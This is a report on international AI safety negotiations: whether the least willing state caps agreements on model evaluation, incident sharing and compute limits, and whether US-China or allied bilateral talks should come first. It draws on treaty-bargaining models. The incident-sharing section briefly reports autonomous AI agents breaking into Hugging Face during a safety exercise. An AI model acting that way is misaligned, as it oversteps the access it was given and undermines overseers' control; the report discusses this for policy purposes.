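# Does the least willing party set the level of international AI safety agreements, and should two-party talks come first?

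## The two questions and the commitments at stake

In international AI safety agreements, governments promise one another to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. People may use AI to mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and AI systems may malfunction or escape human control. So far governments have worked mostly through summits, declarations and codes of conduct, and several have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that many researchers want more than national law because the harms cross borders, competition tempts every state to neglect safety, and checking compliance requires help from other countries, since the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

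No authority can force a state to sign an agreement, which gives governments that want little a strong bargaining position. Does the least willing government set the level for everyone? Political scientists know this claim mainly from Arild Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme. Diplomats talk of the lowest common denominator, and Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, warns that the United Nations' habit of deciding by consensus could reduce AI talks to that level. This report calls this the ceiling effect, meaning that the common commitment can rise no higher than its least willing necessary party accepts. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on which parties are necessary.

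If the least willing state limits what a large group can agree to, an obvious remedy is to start with fewer states. Under a two-party-first approach, two governments settle terms between themselves and then negotiate with a wider group. Whether this helps or hinders the wider agreement is a separate question from whether the limit exists. Two-party talks might be worth having even without such a limit, because they are quicker. And the existence of a limit would not prove that starting with two governments raises it, since the reluctant state may still resist in the wider talks.

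### Three kinds of commitment

*Joint evaluation* means that governments test AI models together, or to a shared method, for dangerous abilities such as hacking, deception or acquiring weapons. In its weakest form, officials only discuss how they test. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release. In a stronger form, two institutes run the same tests on the same model. In the strongest form, which appears in many of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the result determines whether a developer may continue with a model or release it.

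Governments give up more as testing requires more access. Comparing notes reveals little, but a thorough test may require a model's weights, the numerical parameters which allow anyone who has them to run the model. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can choose to regulate at home. Testers also give away information, because a demanding test of a model's cyberattack skills shows the other side which attacks the tester knows about.

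Even the top of this scale provides less certainty than one might expect. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Rewording a prompt can change a score, and nobody can list in advance every way an AI might do harm. It therefore matters who has the burden of proof. Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that it is safe. Treaties that require identical tests could therefore have very different effects, depending on whether developers may proceed until a result causes alarm or must wait until the results are reassuring.

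*Incident sharing* means telling other governments about serious AI accidents, attacks or losses of control. Governments might need it in an incident like the one in 2026, when nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche questions how Washington would have assured Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way if the agents had entered sensitive Chinese systems.

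The weakest version is a telephone line that either side may use when it likes. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that for a duty to report, each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, he said, and would probably need technical staff. That threshold largely determines how demanding the agreement is. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on events that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. A more demanding agreement would also cover what his colleague Melanie Sisson calls unexpected behaviour during AI research, including cases that nobody outside the laboratory noticed.

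A government that reports such things lets its rival learn what its laboratories are building, how the safeguards failed and perhaps how to make them fail again. Triolo thinks how long a channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

A *compute commitment* is a promise to report, limit or open to inspection the computing power used for AI. Compute appeals to people who draft treaties because it is physical and countable, and its supply chain is concentrated. It is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and most proposals regulate any model whose training takes more than a certain number of them. A lower threshold is a higher commitment because it covers more models. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order asked for reports above 10²⁶. The treaty proposals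 in Scholefield and colleagues' review mostly set lower thresholds. Miotti and Wasil propose 10²¹, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴ and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵, so the strictest threshold is one ten-thousandth of the loosest.

The rules that apply above a computing threshold matter as much as where the threshold is set. A duty to report is mild, whereas Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory build models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Any fixed threshold also becomes looser over time, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing. Miotti and Wasil would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need revising every couple of months. If each revision needs everyone's consent, a reluctant state can weaken the treaty just by delaying.

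States with the largest AI developers would give up the most under limits on compute, because they would lose speed in what Chatham House describes as a race for an advantage that no rival could match. Inspection would also expose their data centres. Countries without such developers give up little today, but many depend on American or Chinese technology and worry more about keeping access to it than about strict rules.

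### Depth, breadth and the power to refuse

*Depth* is how much more an agreement makes its parties do than they would have done without it, a definition that follows Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* If every large developer already tests its models before release, a treaty requiring them to do so is shallow. Nobody can observe what the parties would have done without the agreement, so Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at signature, or the trend before it, as a stand-in. They admit that both are crude, and they are probably cruder still in AI, where practice changes within months.

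An agreement can also be deep in one respect and shallow in another. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, treat depth as having several dimensions, including how specific the obligations are and whether anyone monitors and enforces them. For example, a treaty might set an exact compute limit but provide no inspectors. The word "ambitious" is also ambiguous. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, use it for proposals that involve more cooperation, and point out that it could equally mean a large departure from the status quo. In the second sense, a plan to abolish an incident channel is as ambitious as a plan to create one. The first sense is the useful one for judging whether a reluctant party keeps the level of an agreement low.

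*Breadth* is how many of the states that matter to a problem take part. Gilligan (2004) observes in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that most problems don't require every state. For example, only the countries around the Black Sea need to agree on cleaning it up. A compute limit signed by eighty states, but by neither the United States nor China, would have very little breadth.

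*Consensus* means that a text passes only if no participant objects. At an AI summit that works by consensus, one delegation can block a sentence on compute limits even if all the others want it.

A *pivotal party* is a state without which the agreement would fail or be pointless, so its refusal works as a veto under any voting rule. Whether a state is pivotal depends on the commitment. The United States is pivotal to any worldwide cap on the largest training runs, but it would not be pivotal to a testing protocol between the British and Japanese institutes.

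The *fallback* is what happens if states reach no agreement. Either each state acts alone, or an earlier arrangement continues. For example, two governments that fail to agree on stricter incident reports may end up with no reports, or they may keep using a telephone line they set up the year before. Hovi and Sprinz call the fallback the reversion rule, and they argue that the original version of the ceiling effect assumes that states go back to acting alone.

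Negotiators can use differentiated commitments or side payments to deal with a reluctant party. *Differentiated commitments* are obligations that differ between the parties to one agreement. For example, a state with leading AI companies might accept inspections, while a state without them only reports its chip imports. A *side payment* is money, access or a concession on another matter in return for consent. A government might sign a testing agreement to get advanced chips, for instance. Differentiated commitments help less in a *weakest-link problem*, where the lowest individual effort determines everyone's result. If thieves can copy a dangerous model from the worst-guarded of ten laboratories, strong security at the other nine does not help.

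### Words, members and conduct

Suppose ten states negotiate a duty to report large training runs, and one of them dislikes the idea. It may insist on changing "shall report" to "are encouraged to report", in which case all ten sign a weak text. It may refuse to join while the other nine keep the strong text. Or it may sign the strong text and then report only half of its training runs. The least willing state can therefore limit what the text requires, who joins, or what states then do, and someone who looks at only one of the three can easily miss the limit.

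Bernauer and colleagues make much the same division in an earlier draft of their paper, treating bargaining, ratification and compliance as stages at which cooperation can fail. Joining a treaty usually takes two steps. Signing ends the bargaining, and ratification, normally by a legislature, then makes the treaty binding at home. A government may therefore agree to strong terms that its legislature later rejects.

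An agreement that requires little will attract many members, and nearly all of them will comply. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it has chosen easy pieces. Perfect compliance with an AI testing agreement would be little evidence of its effect unless we knew what the companies would have tested without it. However, Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that tightening the limits in a climate treaty achieves nothing more unless the treaty also enforces participation and compliance.

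AI agreements face a further gap between what states promise and what they do, because governments sign them but private companies make most of the important decisions outside China's state-directed laboratories. Chatham House doubts that governments have the computing resources, expertise or legal powers to check on these companies. A state may break a commitment without meaning to because it does not know what its companies are doing.

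### Allies first or rivals first

People who recommend starting with two parties may be recommending either of two quite different things.

In one version, two willing allies set a standard. Their testing institutes agree on a method, show that it works and invite others to adopt it. This can lead to *sequential accession*, in which an agreement starts with its most willing members and admits others later. The pair need not be pivotal. If others join, it is because joining a working arrangement is easier than inventing one, or because they want something members have. The danger is that only the willing join, and that a rival sees the agreement as a group formed against it.

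The other version begins with two rivals whose consent is essential. They settle the main terms, and other states then join, adapt the terms or put up with them. For limits on compute, the rivals are plainly the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such talks directly involve the governments that could block a wider agreement. The ceiling effect remains, because the less willing of the two can still limit how strict the terms are. Other countries may also resent a text they had no part in writing.

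Evidence for one version need not support the other. If two friendly institutes produce a good testing protocol in six months, that shows what trust and similar laws make possible, but it is almost no evidence that Washington and Beijing could do the same. A bargain between rivals might succeed entirely because of their power over other states, which two middle-sized allies would not have. The size of a group is also a poor guide to its membership. Talks can be bilateral (two states), small-group (a chosen few) or multilateral (open to many or all), and any of these may include or leave out the state that matters most.

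### What the different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence settles either question. Formal models show what follows from their assumptions, and changing one assumption can reverse the answer. For example, Gilligan finds that a trade-off between breadth and depth depends on requiring all members to adopt an identical policy. Laboratory experiments provide the cleanest available test of cause and effect because researchers can change a single rule and watch what people do. However, the participants are usually volunteers playing for modest sums, while a minister has to consider voters, generals and companies.

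Statistical studies of treaties cover hundreds of agreements, but only those that governments concluded. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that governments may never negotiate over the hardest problems, or may try and fail. Such data can show that early bilateral deals and later, wider ones tend to go together, but not whether the early deals caused the later ones. Diplomatic histories are better at showing who gave way, when and in return for what, but nobody can rerun a negotiation to test whether a different opening would have changed the result.

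The AI agreements made since 2023 are directly relevant, but they are recent and mostly voluntary, so we can learn more from them about wording and membership than about how members behave. Models and arguments about future agreements also cover inspections and binding caps on compute, but they depend heavily on guesses about what governments would accept.

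## Theory: when the least willing party sets the level

The political scientist Arild Underdal published the law of the least ambitious programme in 1980, in a study of fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic. Hovi and Sprinz trace it to three assumptions. First, an international decision normally needs the consent of every state it applies to. Second, governments judge a proposal by the consequences they expect from it. Third, they care only about their own gains, so a benefit to a neighbour counts neither for nor against a proposal.

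If these assumptions hold, a government will reject any agreement that leaves it worse off than no agreement, however much the others would gain. When the possible agreements are ranked from least to most demanding, each government has a point beyond which it refuses, and the lowest of these points limits what all of them can agree to. In Underdal's words, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". He applied this only to cases where all the significant parties have to agree and they consider the measure on its own merits, without money or concessions on other matters.

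A state may accept a higher level than it prefers. Suppose five states negotiate how many joint model evaluations to carry out each year. State A wants 2, B wants 4, C wants 6, D wants 8 and E wants 10. All five must consent and take part in the same number. Each state is less satisfied the further the number is from the one it wants, and if the talks fail there are no joint evaluations. For A, four evaluations are as far from its preferred number as none, so it will accept anything up to four. Nobody wants fewer than two, so the result lies between two and four, depending on the bargaining. If A can convince the others that it will leave the talks rather than accept a third evaluation, they get two. If the others can make A a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they get almost four. The least willing state therefore sets a ceiling, but does not necessarily get the level it prefers.

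### Leaving the reluctant state out, or paying it

In 1998 Underdal restricted the law to pivotal parties, meaning those the others can't do without. If the other four states can do without A, the least willing party becomes B, which will accept up to eight, and the result moves to between four and eight. But if the only companies whose models are worth testing are in A, the other four have nothing to evaluate without it, so A's limit still applies.

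A powerful state isn't necessarily pivotal. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. But this is limited evidence, because a treaty can survive legally without a state whose emissions matter a great deal to the result. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, concludes that governments can overcome Underdal's law by negotiating only among the most important countries. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly recommends negotiating with the twenty or so largest emitters. Both proposals remove reluctant minor states from the talks, but they don't help when an important state is reluctant.

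A side payment can help, because Underdal's condition that states judge the measure only on its own merits no longer holds. Suppose C, D and E want to raise the common number of evaluations from four to six. Six is two further from A's preferred number than four is, so A needs compensation worth two evaluations. B, which would also rather stay at four, may ask for the same. C, D and E gain two each, or six in total, so they can pay both and keep some of the gain. A further rise to eight would not be worthwhile, because D and E would gain four in total while A, B and C would lose six.

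Payments give A a reason to exaggerate its reluctance, but they don't have to go to the least willing state. When the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power stations in the 1980s, Hovi and Sprinz report, other governments compensated the countries that had sided with Britain, the least ambitious member. This left Britain alone, and it gave way. Underdal accepted that arguments, payments and pressure can move a reluctant state, but he still thought that the international system favours those who oppose new measures, because the burden of proof falls on those who want them.

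### Four limits to the law

The first limit Hovi and Sprinz identify is that some international bodies do not require unanimity, although most environmental bodies do in practice. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch rules by a three-quarters majority. European governments failed to agree unanimously on catalytic converters for small cars in the late 1980s, but succeeded after they switched to majority voting. In the five-state example, a majority would choose six, the middle state's preference. However, Gilligan observes that an outvoted state can refuse to sign a treaty, unlike an outvoted electoral district, which must obey the law. Majority voting therefore overcomes a state's reluctance only if that state already belongs to an organisation it does not want to leave.

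The second limit applies when the fallback is an earlier arrangement. Suppose the five states already carry out three joint evaluations a year. A would like to cut this to two and can veto any increase, but now the other four can veto the cut. The United Nations sanctions on Iraq worked similarly. In 1990 any permanent member of the Security Council could have prevented them. Once they were in force, no member could lift them alone, and any permanent member could veto their removal.

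This gives supporters of AI safety agreements a reason to accept a modest first step, such as an incident channel, if it stays in force until everyone agrees to end it. But the easier it is for a party to leave, the less this rule protects the agreement. Hovi and Sprinz note that leaving an environmental treaty may harm a state less than leaving the European Union. Abandoning an informal testing arrangement would probably do even less harm.

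The third limit is that unanimity can even favour ambition. At the European Union's treaty conference of 1996–97, Britain led a group of governments that wanted to curb the European Court of Justice, partly by reducing what states had to pay for breaking European law. The proposals failed because they needed unanimous support. Unanimity can also favour ambition when an existing arrangement requires more than anyone wants. Suppose our five states have to carry out eleven evaluations a year, and each proposes the number it wants instead. E, which wants ten, would rather keep eleven than drop to eight, so it vetoes the other four proposals. The other states prefer ten to eleven, so they accept E's proposal, the most ambitious of the five.

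The last limit is the order of voting. Suppose only C and E are negotiating, with no existing arrangement. C wants six evaluations and E wants ten, but each prefers the other's number to nothing. If they vote on ten first, C vetoes it, knowing that E will then accept six. If they vote on six first, E vetoes it and gets ten for the same reason, so the order alone determines the result. This is perhaps the least important of the four limits for treaty-making, because it requires that a rejected proposal stay rejected, and diplomats can usually bring one back.

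### Veto players and the joint-decision trap

Two related theories are easy to confuse with Underdal's law. One comes from George Tsebelis, who studies mainly domestic politics. He defines *veto players* as individuals or groups who must agree before the status quo can change. Adding veto players, or widening the differences between what they want, makes change harder or at best no easier. A veto player that controls the agenda can choose the change it likes best from those the others would accept. Tsebelis predicts that existing policy is hard to move in either direction, not that the least ambitious proposal wins.

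Fritz Scharpf developed the idea of the *joint-decision trap* in the 1980s from studies of West Germany and the European Community. In both, central decisions required unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement among the member governments. A policy may suit every government when they adopt it, but if circumstances change, a single government that still benefits can keep it in place. Scharpf adds that the members may have lost the power to act on their own, so they can neither repair the joint policy nor replace it.

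Underdal's law fits the first negotiation of an agreement, when no party has existing terms to defend, and the other two theories fit later revisions. An AI treaty could easily suffer from both problems if a reluctant state first kept the compute limit loose and then blocked every later revision. But Hovi and Sprinz caution against treating the trap as inescapable, because European environmental policy expanded under the unanimity rule.

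### When members may promise different things

In the five-state example, all members had to accept the same number. Gilligan argues that this requirement, not the presence of reluctant states, creates the trade-off between breadth and depth.

He begins with the usual argument for small clubs, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom formulated it in 1998. If eleven states belong to a club and vote by majority on a single pollution limit, the sixth-strictest state's preference wins. If only the five strictest belong, the third-strictest state's preference wins, and the limit is much stricter. On this view, early members should keep the other states out until those states are more willing to limit pollution.

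In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a list of members and a separate pollution level for each. If any invited state refuses, the talks go to another round with a randomly chosen proposer. Once they agree, if a member cheats, the others return to their old pollution levels for a period. The proposer wants to demand as much as it can, so it offers each state just enough to make it sign, or just enough to keep it from cheating if that takes more.

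In his example, without a treaty, four of five states would each emit 1 unit and the fifth, reluctant state would emit 2, for a total of 6. In a treaty with all five, the proposer emits 0.51, the three ordinary members emit 0.11 each, and the reluctant state emits 1.34, for a total of about 2.2. If the treaty leaves out the reluctant state, the proposer emits 0.47, the ordinary members emit 0.33 each, and the outsider still emits 2, for a total of about 3.5. The ordinary members cut more when the reluctant state joins because they benefit from even its modest cut, and the proposer can demand bigger cuts from them in return.

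If Gilligan's model requires every member to emit the same amount, the agreed level becomes a weighted average of the members' wishes, and sometimes no level is acceptable to all. The trade-off then returns. It also appears in *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008), which models a leading state that demands the same effort from every member. A very powerful leader in this model prefers a few members who contribute a lot, while a weaker leader gathers more members and asks less of each. This doesn't contradict Gilligan, since the model covers only agreements with equal effort.

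With differentiated commitments, each of our five states could take part in as many joint evaluations as it wants, provided another state joins it in each one. Only E wants a ninth and tenth evaluation, so E stops at eight. The table counts each state's participation in an evaluation separately.

| Rule | Evaluations a year per member | Total participations |
|---|---|---|
| Same number for all five, unanimous | 2 to 4 | 10 to 20 |
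| A left out, not pivotal | 4 to 8 | 16 to 32 |
| A left out, pivotal | 0 | 0 |
| Differentiated commitments | 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8 | 28 |
| Side payments, same number for all | 6 | 30 |

Leaving A out could produce the largest total, but only if B agrees to twice what it wants. Differentiated commitments don't require any party to do more than it wants or to pay.

Gilligan acknowledges an important weakness in his model. The model assumes that if the reluctant state refuses to join, nobody cuts pollution while the talks continue, so that state can't stay out and benefit from the others' cuts. In practice, states often can do this, and in Gilligan's own figures the reluctant state would be better off outside the four-member treaty than inside the five-member one.

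### When states prefer to stay outside

The economist Scott Barrett studies agreements that any state is free to stay out of. He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Cooperation under such a treaty can be low even when no state has a veto and all states are equally willing.

The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a numerical version of Barrett's 1992 model. There are ten identical countries, and each receives

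10*Q* − *q*²/8

where *Q* is the amount of pollution that all ten remove together and *q* is the amount the country removes itself. Everyone benefits from every unit removed, but each country pays for its own. Acting alone, each removes 40 units and earns 3,800. If all ten cooperated fully, each would remove 400 and earn 20,000.

If three of ten countries form a treaty and choose the cuts that are best for the three together, each member removes 120 units and earns 4,600, while each outsider removes 40 and earns 6,200. If a fourth country joined, the four members would remove 160 units each, and total removal would rise by 240. That increase would be worth 2,400 to the newcomer, but its own costs would rise by 3,000, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three members, and the ten countries together earn 57,200 of a possible 200,000, even though they all have the same preferences and none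 has vetoed anything.

The number three comes from this formula. With other formulas, Barrett's stable treaties range from no members to all countries. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses a simpler model to explain when every country will cooperate. A country that cooperates pays a cost *c* and receives a benefit *d* for each cooperating country, including itself. With *N* countries, full cooperation is worthwhile only if *dN* is greater than *c*. To deter a country from leaving, the remaining *N* − 1 must threaten to stop cooperating too. The threat is credible only if they would gain nothing by continuing to cooperate without that country, which means that *d*(*N* − 1) is no greater than *c*.

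For example, if the cost is 10 and the benefit is 4, three countries can sustain full cooperation. If one leaves, the other two would each bear a cost of 10 for a benefit of 8, so they would stop. With four countries, the remaining three would still gain from cooperating, so the fourth can leave without causing them to stop. Under the two conditions, each country's gain from full cooperation can never exceed *d*, the benefit of one country's effort. Barrett therefore concludes that nearly 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gain is small.

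If the game is repeated, countries can punish each other later for cheating, but this sustains cooperation only if the threat is believable. The FAO study considers a threat to end cooperation for ever after any cheating. In theory, this works for any number of countries, provided they value next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. But the threat is not believable, because after someone cheats, every country would gain by cooperating again, including those carrying out the punishment. In one set of calculations with believable threats, the largest number of countries able to sustain full cooperation rises from 67 to 102 as the gains from cooperation fall by more than half.

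In Barrett's model, two countries are a special case because they can sustain cooperation whenever it benefits them. If one leaves, the other has no partner and stops cooperating too. This is an argument for agreements with few members, but it applies only if no other country contributes to the problem. A compute limit between the United States and China would fit the model as long as no third country could train comparable AI systems. If others could, both countries would have to worry about what outsiders gained from their restraint.

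Excluding a party that would veto an agreement lets the others proceed, but a free-rider wants to be left out, so free-riding requires a different remedy. Barrett argues that a treaty needs a credible penalty for staying out, and that the same penalty will then deter cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave as though it had left. For AI, this works only if the other members detect the cheating, and they may not know about a secret training run, although they would know if a government withdrew from a compute treaty.

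A treaty can also attract members by asking less of them. Under a weaker assumption about how rationally states behave, Barrett (2018) finds that countries often do better with a broad, shallow treaty than with a narrow, deep one. Domestic politics can undo this advantage. *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* (2020) models national leaders who join a treaty and then appoint someone else to decide on emissions. Their choice of delegate cancels all the extra participation a modest treaty would have attracted. But if the delegates also decide whether to join, the leaders can obtain their ideal result.

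### Which AI commitments must be the same for everyone

Gilligan suspects that states need an identical policy when agreeing on one policy is the whole point, as with a shared currency. Joint evaluations partly fit this description, because institutes must use the same methods to compare results. But they can run different numbers of tests, and a small country can send two specialists while a large one provides the computers. Testing usually isn't a weakest-link problem either, because one good institute that discovers a widely used model helps people make weapons can warn everyone. It becomes one if governments want a failed test to prevent release, because a developer then needs only one permissive country, provided that people elsewhere can download the model from there.

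Incident sharing requires a common definition of an incident. Otherwise, a government that receives no reports can't tell whether nothing happened or the other side set a higher threshold. Beyond that, reporting duties can differ, because each report is useful even if another country reports less. Rivals may still insist on equal duties, since neither wants to reveal more than it learns, but negotiators might satisfy this political demand with a concession on another issue.

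Compute commitments contain both kinds of problem. Duties to report and to admit inspectors can vary with the size of a country's AI industry. A cap on the largest training runs is different if a single dangerous model could harm everyone. Suppose four countries set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP and a fifth sets it at 10²⁶. Developers who want to exceed the lower cap can move to the fifth country, if it has the chips. The effective limit is then 10²⁶, whether or not the fifth country signs the treaty, and stricter caps in the other four would achieve little. Protection of model weights from theft likewise depends on the country with the weakest security.

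The countries that matter in these weakest-link problems are those with enough chips to train a dangerous model, or with model weights worth stealing. The others can try to raise the laxest country's standard by paying for better security or by withholding chips. If that country fears the danger as much as they do, it may need only assurance that they will keep to the limit too, a problem researchers study in minimum-effort experiments. Assurance won't be enough if it expects to gain an advantage by training larger models than its rivals.

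## Theory: does the order of talks matter?

A state whose participation is necessary can limit how strong an agreement is, no matter when it joins the talks. But the order of talks can change what each state faces if it refuses, because states that agree early write terms that the others must then accept, reject or try to change. Formal models of this process produce different results, mainly because they make different assumptions about voting, payments and what happens after a refusal.

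### Starting with the most willing

Many international organisations begin with a few members and grow. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), argue that founders can have a rational motive for starting small. In their model of sequential accession, all members follow one policy, such as a limit on pollution, and can change it only by a two-thirds vote.

Suppose there are 31 states, numbered from most willing (1) to most reluctant (31), and a change needs 21 votes. If the limit is where state 11 wants it, 20 states would like a weaker limit and ten a stricter one, so neither side has enough votes. If the limit is where state 10 wants it, 21 states would like a weaker one, which is enough to change it. The same count from the other end shows that state 21's preference is the weakest limit that can last. Any limit from state 11's preference to state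 21's is therefore stable once the members have adopted it.

The limit's final position within this range depends on who joined first. If all 31 states join at the start, the limit ends up near the middle, at state 16's preference. Suppose instead that the five most willing states found the organisation, choose the limit state 3 wants, and admit the others one by one in order of willingness. Once state 8 has joined, states 4 to 8 all want a weaker limit, but they have only five of the eight votes and need six. When state 9 joins, they have six votes out of nine and can weaken the limit, but only as far as state 4 will support. By the time all 31 states are members, the limit has weakened to about state 11's preference. This is still stricter than in the inclusive treaty, although the members and their preferences are the same.

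The gap can widen if states become more willing over time. In the inclusive treaty, a stricter limit needs 21 votes, so the limit stays the same until state 21 wants a stricter one, and then tightens only as fast as state 21's preference does, even if the first twenty states want a much stricter limit. A club of the five most willing states needs only four votes, so its limit can tighten as fast as state 4's preference does. The club can also delay admitting other states until they will accept something close to its limit.

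However, those states have no obligations while they wait. Gilligan also notes that when one level is set for everyone, the most willing members may, oddly, pollute more than they did before and still comply. The founders of some important organisations did the opposite of what the model recommends. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the world's market economies, and admitted some of the most protectionist states early on.

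An agreement that starts small does not need strict terms either. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a coalition that can start small and grow large when its members cooperate only partially. In this model, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements produce more welfare than narrow, deep and long-lived ones, and no country is worse off. Downs and colleagues compared their argument with data on real organisations, and Weber tested gradual growth in the laboratory.

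### Why this is a poor argument for starting with rivals

The argument for sequential accession depends on three conditions. The founders must be the most willing states, members must be able to change the terms by majority vote, and other states' preferences must move predictably towards the founders'. Without the last condition, the founders can't know whether a state they leave out will be ready in five years or never.

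Two rivals may well fail the first condition, since governments would choose them for their power to block an agreement, not for their willingness. By the same arithmetic, if the five most reluctant of the 31 states start the organisation and then admit progressively more willing ones, the limit ends at about state 21's preference, which is worse than if all the states had joined at once. Pairing a willing state with a reluctant one does not solve this, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both, which gives the reluctant state a veto.

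The second condition is also unmet, because governments have no body in which a majority could impose a compute limit on the rest. Founders can protect strict terms better under consensus than under a two-thirds rule, because any one of them can block a weakening. But consensus also lets the most reluctant member block any tightening, including updates to a compute threshold.

It is hard to say whether governments' preferences on AI will converge. A serious accident might make all governments more cautious, while a close race might make the leading countries less cautious. The model fits two willing allies better than two rivals, provided it is safe to bring in the other states later.

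### One text or many

Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* considers a leading state, the founder, that wants others to join an agreement and has to compensate them for their costs. If the founder offers every state the same text and the same incentive, the incentive must be large enough for the state with the highest costs. The other states then get more than they needed, an excess called the *member surplus*. Separate deals avoid this surplus but increase *transaction costs*, the costs of drafting, negotiating and safeguarding agreements. Among a hundred states, a single founder would need 99 deals, while a deal between every pair would require 4,950.

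For example, suppose that four states would each join a testing agreement for an incentive worth 1, while a fifth wants 10, and that each text costs 2 to negotiate and maintain. One text for all five costs the founder 52, because every state gets the 10 that the fifth wants. Five separate deals cost 24. The cheapest way to include everyone is a common text for the first four and a separate deal with the fifth, which costs 18 in total. The founder should leave the fifth state out if its membership is worth less to the founder than the 12 its separate deal costs.

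Thompson and Verdier therefore expect one multilateral text where only transaction costs are high, bilateral deals where only the member surplus is high, and a mixture where both are high. They expect the most exclusion in the last case. Their examples are foreign investment, which is governed by more than 2,700 bilateral treaties; human rights, where multilateral treaties dominate; and climate and trade, where agreements combine both forms. The examples are plausible, but Thompson and Verdier chose them and rated their costs, so this is not a strong test. Compute commitments look most like the climate case because costs differ greatly between countries, the effects cross borders, and cheating may be hard to detect. One would therefore expect a common text, special terms for a few states, and some states outside the agreement.

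In this model, the separate deal goes to a reluctant state. This is a reason for Washington to negotiate separately with Beijing on compute, but not to do so first, because the founder makes all its offers at the same time.

Separate deals also lose their advantage if the founder can't tell how reluctant each state is. In the example, all five states would then claim to need 10, so five separate deals would cost 60, more than the single text. Thompson and Verdier conclude that the founder should instead make one offer and let states sort themselves by accepting or refusing it.

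### What a first deal does to those outside

*Negotiating free trade* (Aghion, Antràs and Helpman, 2007) models the choice between negotiating with countries all at once and one at a time. A leading country wants a trade agreement with two others, *a* and *b*. It can make offers to both at once, in which case a single refusal means no agreement. Or it can make an offer to *a* first and then invite *b* to join. If *b* refuses, the deal between the leader and *a* remains in force. The leader can make side payments and its offers are final, so it pays each country just enough to make it accept.

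Let *W(abc)* be the total value to the three countries of an agreement between them all, *W(a)* and *W(b)* what *a* and *b* would each get with no agreement, and *F(b)* what *b* would get if it stayed outside a deal between the other two. The leader is left with

*W(abc)* − *W(a)* − *W(b)* if it negotiates with both at once, and

*W(abc)* − *W(a)* − *F(b)* if it starts with *a*.

The two orders differ only in what *b* gets by refusing. If a deal between the leader and *a* would harm *b*, *b* will join later for less, so the leader prefers to negotiate in sequence. If that deal would benefit *b*, the leader does better by negotiating with both at once, before *b* can get those benefits without joining.

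The numbers below are invented to show the possible results. Each country gets 10 without an agreement. Because *a* and *b* are alike, it does not matter which of them the leader approaches first.

| Effect of the first deal | Total for the pair | Outsider gets | Total for all three | Leader gets: pair only | Leader gets: all at once | Leader gets: pair, then third | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
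| Harms the outsider | 25 | 6 | 45 | 15 | 25 | 29 | All three, in sequence |
| Benefits the outsider | 25 | 14 | 45 | 15 | 25 | 21 | All three, at once |
| Harms the outsider, and the wide deal is worth little | 22 | 4 | 28 | 12 | 8 | 14 | All three, but only in sequence |
| Benefits the outsider, and the pair's deal is worth a lot | 26 | 13 | 34 | 16 | 14 | 11 | The pair only |

In the first two rows, the three countries together gain more from the wide agreement than from any narrower arrangement. Aghion and colleagues prove that in this case the leader always brings in both other countries, and the order of talks affects only how much each country gets. In the first row, the leader gains 4 by negotiating in sequence, and the last country loses the same amount.

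The other two rows show that the order of talks can decide whether a wide agreement is reached. In the third row, the leader would rather have no agreement than pay both countries at once, because it would keep only 8. But once it has a deal with *a*, it can bring in *b* cheaply. Trade economists call such a first deal a building block. In the last row, the first deal is a stumbling block, because the leader prefers to stop at a two-party deal but would have accepted a wide agreement if it had to negotiate with both countries together.

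In the third row, the wide agreement makes the three governments worse off in total than no agreement, with 28 instead of 30. It can still be good for the public. In the trade examples that Aghion and colleagues use for these two cases, governments care only about producers' profits and ignore consumers' gains from free trade. A government that listens mainly to its AI companies might similarly undervalue a safety agreement.

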